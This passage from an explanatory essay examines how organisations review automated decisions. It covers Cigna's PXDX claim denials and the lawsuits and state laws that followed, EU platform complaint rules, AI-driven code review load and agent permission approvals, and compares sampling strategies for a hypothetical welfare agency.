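In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna accepted the test or procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000.

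At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than one reviewer's working month at the imaginary agency. Cigna allowed much more time for prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment. Its dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for each one, according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for national health insurance. Some of Cigna's medical directors complained that even four minutes was too little to do a good job. At four minutes each, the PXDX denials would have occupied about 83 doctors for the whole two months.

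The expense of human review had protected patients from some denials, and PXDX removed that protection. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. With ordinary review, those denials might have cost more than they saved. An organisation that says it has too many decisions to review may have created many of them by reducing the cost of refusing claims.

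Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PXDX, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong. Some were surely correct under the company's policies, but 1.2 seconds is too short for a reviewer to check whether a denial is correct.

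Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would review the other 285,000 again. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after receiving a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

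### Courts and legislators respond

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they used the system. The judge held that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny a request as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

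This ruling decided whether the patients had a case to argue, so the judge had to assume their factual allegations were true. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it said that its directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they can and would reverse denials if an appeal supplied evidence of medical need.

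The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims about how Cigna had made its decisions. Patients may therefore be able to stop a sham review without proving that a real one would have led to payment. Finding out who had a sham review is harder. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about the process because Cigna produced evidence that PXDX had not handled their cases. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The California court had planned a trial for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

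State legislators moved faster, passing several laws in 2025 that the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises. Nebraska does not allow an AI output to be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. Maryland requires insurers' AI tools to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and lets the state inspect the tools. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to use "independent medical judgement", according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026). Texas went furthest by barring an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", according to the AMA, the main American doctors' association.

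In 2026, seven more states passed laws on AI in health insurance, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article from RISE, an organisation for health insurance professionals. These laws may face federal opposition. InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* describes a presidential executive order that seeks to pre-empt most state regulation of AI.

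The wording of these laws matters less than staffing. Under a "sole basis" rule, an insurer could argue that a doctor who glanced at the diagnosis code supplied a second basis. Arizona's standard is harder to meet with a batch signature, but an insurer that issues 150,000 denials a month still needs about 83 doctors to spend four minutes on each. California's rule that a competent professional must decide already existed when Cigna's doctors were signing 300,000 denials. A regulator could ask each insurer for its number of denials, its number of reviewing doctors and their hours, and calculate the longest possible average review time without opening any files.

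### Complaints about online platforms

Platforms that moderate users' posts make far more decisions than any insurer. They have sent billions of explanations for removing or restricting content to a public database run by the European Commission. The EU's Digital Services Act requires human involvement when users complain about a decision, rather than for every post. Article 20 lets users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

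A hypothetical example shows why the law puts human reviewers at the complaint stage. If a platform makes 100 million moderation decisions a month, it would need about 13,900 reviewers to spend one minute on each. If users complain about 0.5% of those decisions, 347 reviewers could spend five minutes on each of the 500,000 complaints.

The rule also covers some errors that appeals usually miss. A person who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, so somebody has a motive to object whether the platform wrongly removes a post or wrongly keeps it. At the welfare agency, nobody complains about a wrongful grant. But the rule doesn't help users who never complain, and it leaves some doubt about how much a person must do. "Supervision" could mean that a trained employee decides each complaint with a system's help, but a platform might prefer to read it as letting one employee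 watch over software that resolves thousands. The ban on relying solely on automation supports the stricter reading, since an employee who only watches over the software contributes nothing to most of the results.

### When output doubles

Software companies have had a rapid increase in the amount of work to review, and they keep unusually good records of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

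The company coped mostly by relying less on human review and more on automated review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and may have fallen slightly.

This is evidence that an organisation can cut human review without an obvious collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing review was useless. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also did not assign changes at random to more or less review, so they can't isolate the effect of reviewing less.

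The result is still weaker evidence about decisions on people. People often notice a faulty code change because a program crashes or a customer complains, and the company has good reason to fix it. A wrongful refusal of benefits looks like any other refusal, and it saves the agency money. The nearest equivalent to a reversed code change is a successful appeal, which depends on the claimant knowing that something went wrong. A constant error rate is also less reassuring when each error harms a different person. If the agency doubled its claims to 200,000 a month and still got 2% wrong, 4,000 people would receive a wrong decision each month instead of 2,000.

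Counting reviewed cases can also hide a decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people formally reviewed about 80% of code changes made without detectable AI use, much the same as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers left less than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and 36% as many on changes made with AI.

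AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, produce a similar stream of decisions for a single user. Many ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since most of the requests may be harmless. Figures the company published a month earlier suggest that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often while it worked. Supervising this way takes less attention, but any harmful step the user doesn't notice in time goes through.

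### Ways to ration attention

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what to review. Each method of choosing leaves its own kind of error unseen.

| Method | How it works | Errors it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Review by stakes | People read the cases where a mistake would do most harm | Small errors, even if there are thousands |
| Review of uncertain cases | People read the cases the system is least sure about | Errors the system makes with confidence |
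| Random samples | People read a fixed share, picked by chance | Nearly all individual errors, and rare faults |
| Review on appeal | People read the cases that somebody contests | Errors that nobody notices or has a reason to contest |
| Audit of totals | People compare rates over time and between groups | Errors that leave the rates looking normal |
| Limits set in advance | People bar certain outputs or send certain cases to staff | Errors that nobody foresaw |

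Reviewing by stakes requires estimating both the chance of a mistake and the damage it would do. A €6,000 claim with a 1% chance of error has an expected loss of €60, while a €300 claim with a 5% chance has an expected loss of €15, so the reviewer should read the larger claim first. But if the agency leaves 20,000 of the small claims unread, about 1,000 people lose €300 each. The Cigna denials were mostly for tests costing a few hundred dollars, the kind of case this method neglects. The estimate also depends on who makes it, because an agency would barely notice a €300 loss that would cover a month's food for some claimants.

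Limits set in advance (anticipatory control) require almost no reviewing time per case, but their effectiveness is limited by how well the people who write them foresee the cases that will arise.

Sometimes the best answer is to remove the need for a decision. A California law, SB 306, removes prior authorization for health services that insurers approve at least 90% of the time, according to *New Laws 2026*. When nearly every request is approved, reviewing them mostly causes delay. Insurers will pay for some treatments they would have refused, but nobody has to check those refusals.

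### Fourteen reviewers, two methods

Suppose the welfare agency can afford 14 reviewers and wants them to spend ten minutes on each file. They could then read about 10,000 of the 100,000 monthly claims. The agency could give them the 10,000 claims with scores closest to the payment threshold of 0.8, or 10,000 picked at random. In both cases, assume reviewers catch half of the wrong outputs they see and overturn 1% of the correct ones. Real catch rates vary widely, so these numbers only illustrate the difference between the methods.

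Claims near the threshold should contain more errors than average. If they contain 800 of the month's 2,000 errors, reviewers correct 400 and create 92 by overturning correct outputs, so the total falls to 1,692. The random files contain only about 200 errors. Reviewers correct 100 and create 98, so the total falls only to 1,998, and the random sample is almost useless for correcting individual decisions.

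A random sample is more likely to catch the errors affecting the 300 people whom the software refuses each month because it misreads back wages. The woman in the earlier example scored 0.35, far below the threshold, because the software got her income wrong. If the others scored similarly, none of their files would ever reach a reviewer under the first method, but a random sample would include about 30 of them every month. If reviewers recorded the reason for each error and somebody compared the reasons, the agency could find and fix the fault, which would prevent about 300 wrongful refusals a month.

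Combining the two kinds of review gets most of the benefits of both. The agency could use 9,000 reviews for claims near the threshold and 1,000 for a random sample. In any month, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one back-wages refusal, and over six months it would include about 18. It would also give a rough estimate of how often the software is wrong. If careful checking found 20 errors in 1,000 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

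A fault that affects only ten people a month has about a one in ten chance of appearing in such a sample. Those people depend on appeals, and on an official who believes them even when the totals look normal.

### Should an agency automate what it can't review?

One position is that no organisation should automate a decision that nobody has time to review. The best argument for it is that agencies often lack the time because they choose to spend the money on something else. To spend ten minutes on each of the 30,000 refusals, the welfare agency needs 42 reviewers, who cost €210,000 a month at €5,000 each. If 1,000 of the refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half, each corrected refusal costs €420, before counting any wrongful grants the reviewers cause. That is less than one month's income support if the benefit is €500, and a wrongful refusal can last many months.

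The position is much weaker if it covers every decision. Without the software, the agency's 100 caseworkers would fall far behind and most claimants would wait, including many whom the software would have paid correctly and immediately. Caseworkers make mistakes too. For card payments or spam filters, a rule against unreviewed automation would effectively ban the service. Under this position, individuals give up speed, and sometimes accuracy, in return for knowing that a person reviewed their case.

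The opposite position is that control over the whole system can replace reviewing individual cases. Testing, sample checks, audits and limits set in advance can prevent many errors at once, while a reviewer corrects them one at a time. Limits set in advance may also be the only workable control over AI agents that act too fast for people to correct, as Baum and Laux expect.

But these methods act on the process as a whole, while a claimant lives with one decision. An agency that accepts a 2% error rate because its audits are good has accepted that 2,000 people a month will get a wrong result, without knowing who they are. The woman with the back wages loses the chance that somebody will notice her case before the rent is due, and she won't be heard unless she appeals. An audit that later finds the fault won't help her unless the agency also reopens old cases.

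The Cigna case is a warning about this position as well as about hurried doctors. The company had firm control over its whole system. It chose which tests to put on the list, forecast how many claims it would deny and how much it would save, and sent its doctors monthly scorecards. It even predicted a "negative customer experience" in a presentation about the nerve test. Managers understood the system well and used their control to reduce costs. Such control protects the people affected only if somebody outside the organisation can see the error rates and force a change, or if the organisation itself bears the consequences of its mistakes.

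The two positions are easier to reconcile for particular decisions than in general. The agency could let software pay claims alone and check samples for wrongful grants, since a claimant who receives money by mistake is not in immediate need. But the harm from refusing income support begins at once, and few people appeal, so the agency should either employ the 42 reviewers or hold back the refusals it can't review and keep paying in the meantime. If 14 reviewers read 10,000 refusals and the agency paid €500 on each of the other 20,000, the payments would come to €10 million a month, compared with €140,000 for 28 more reviewers.
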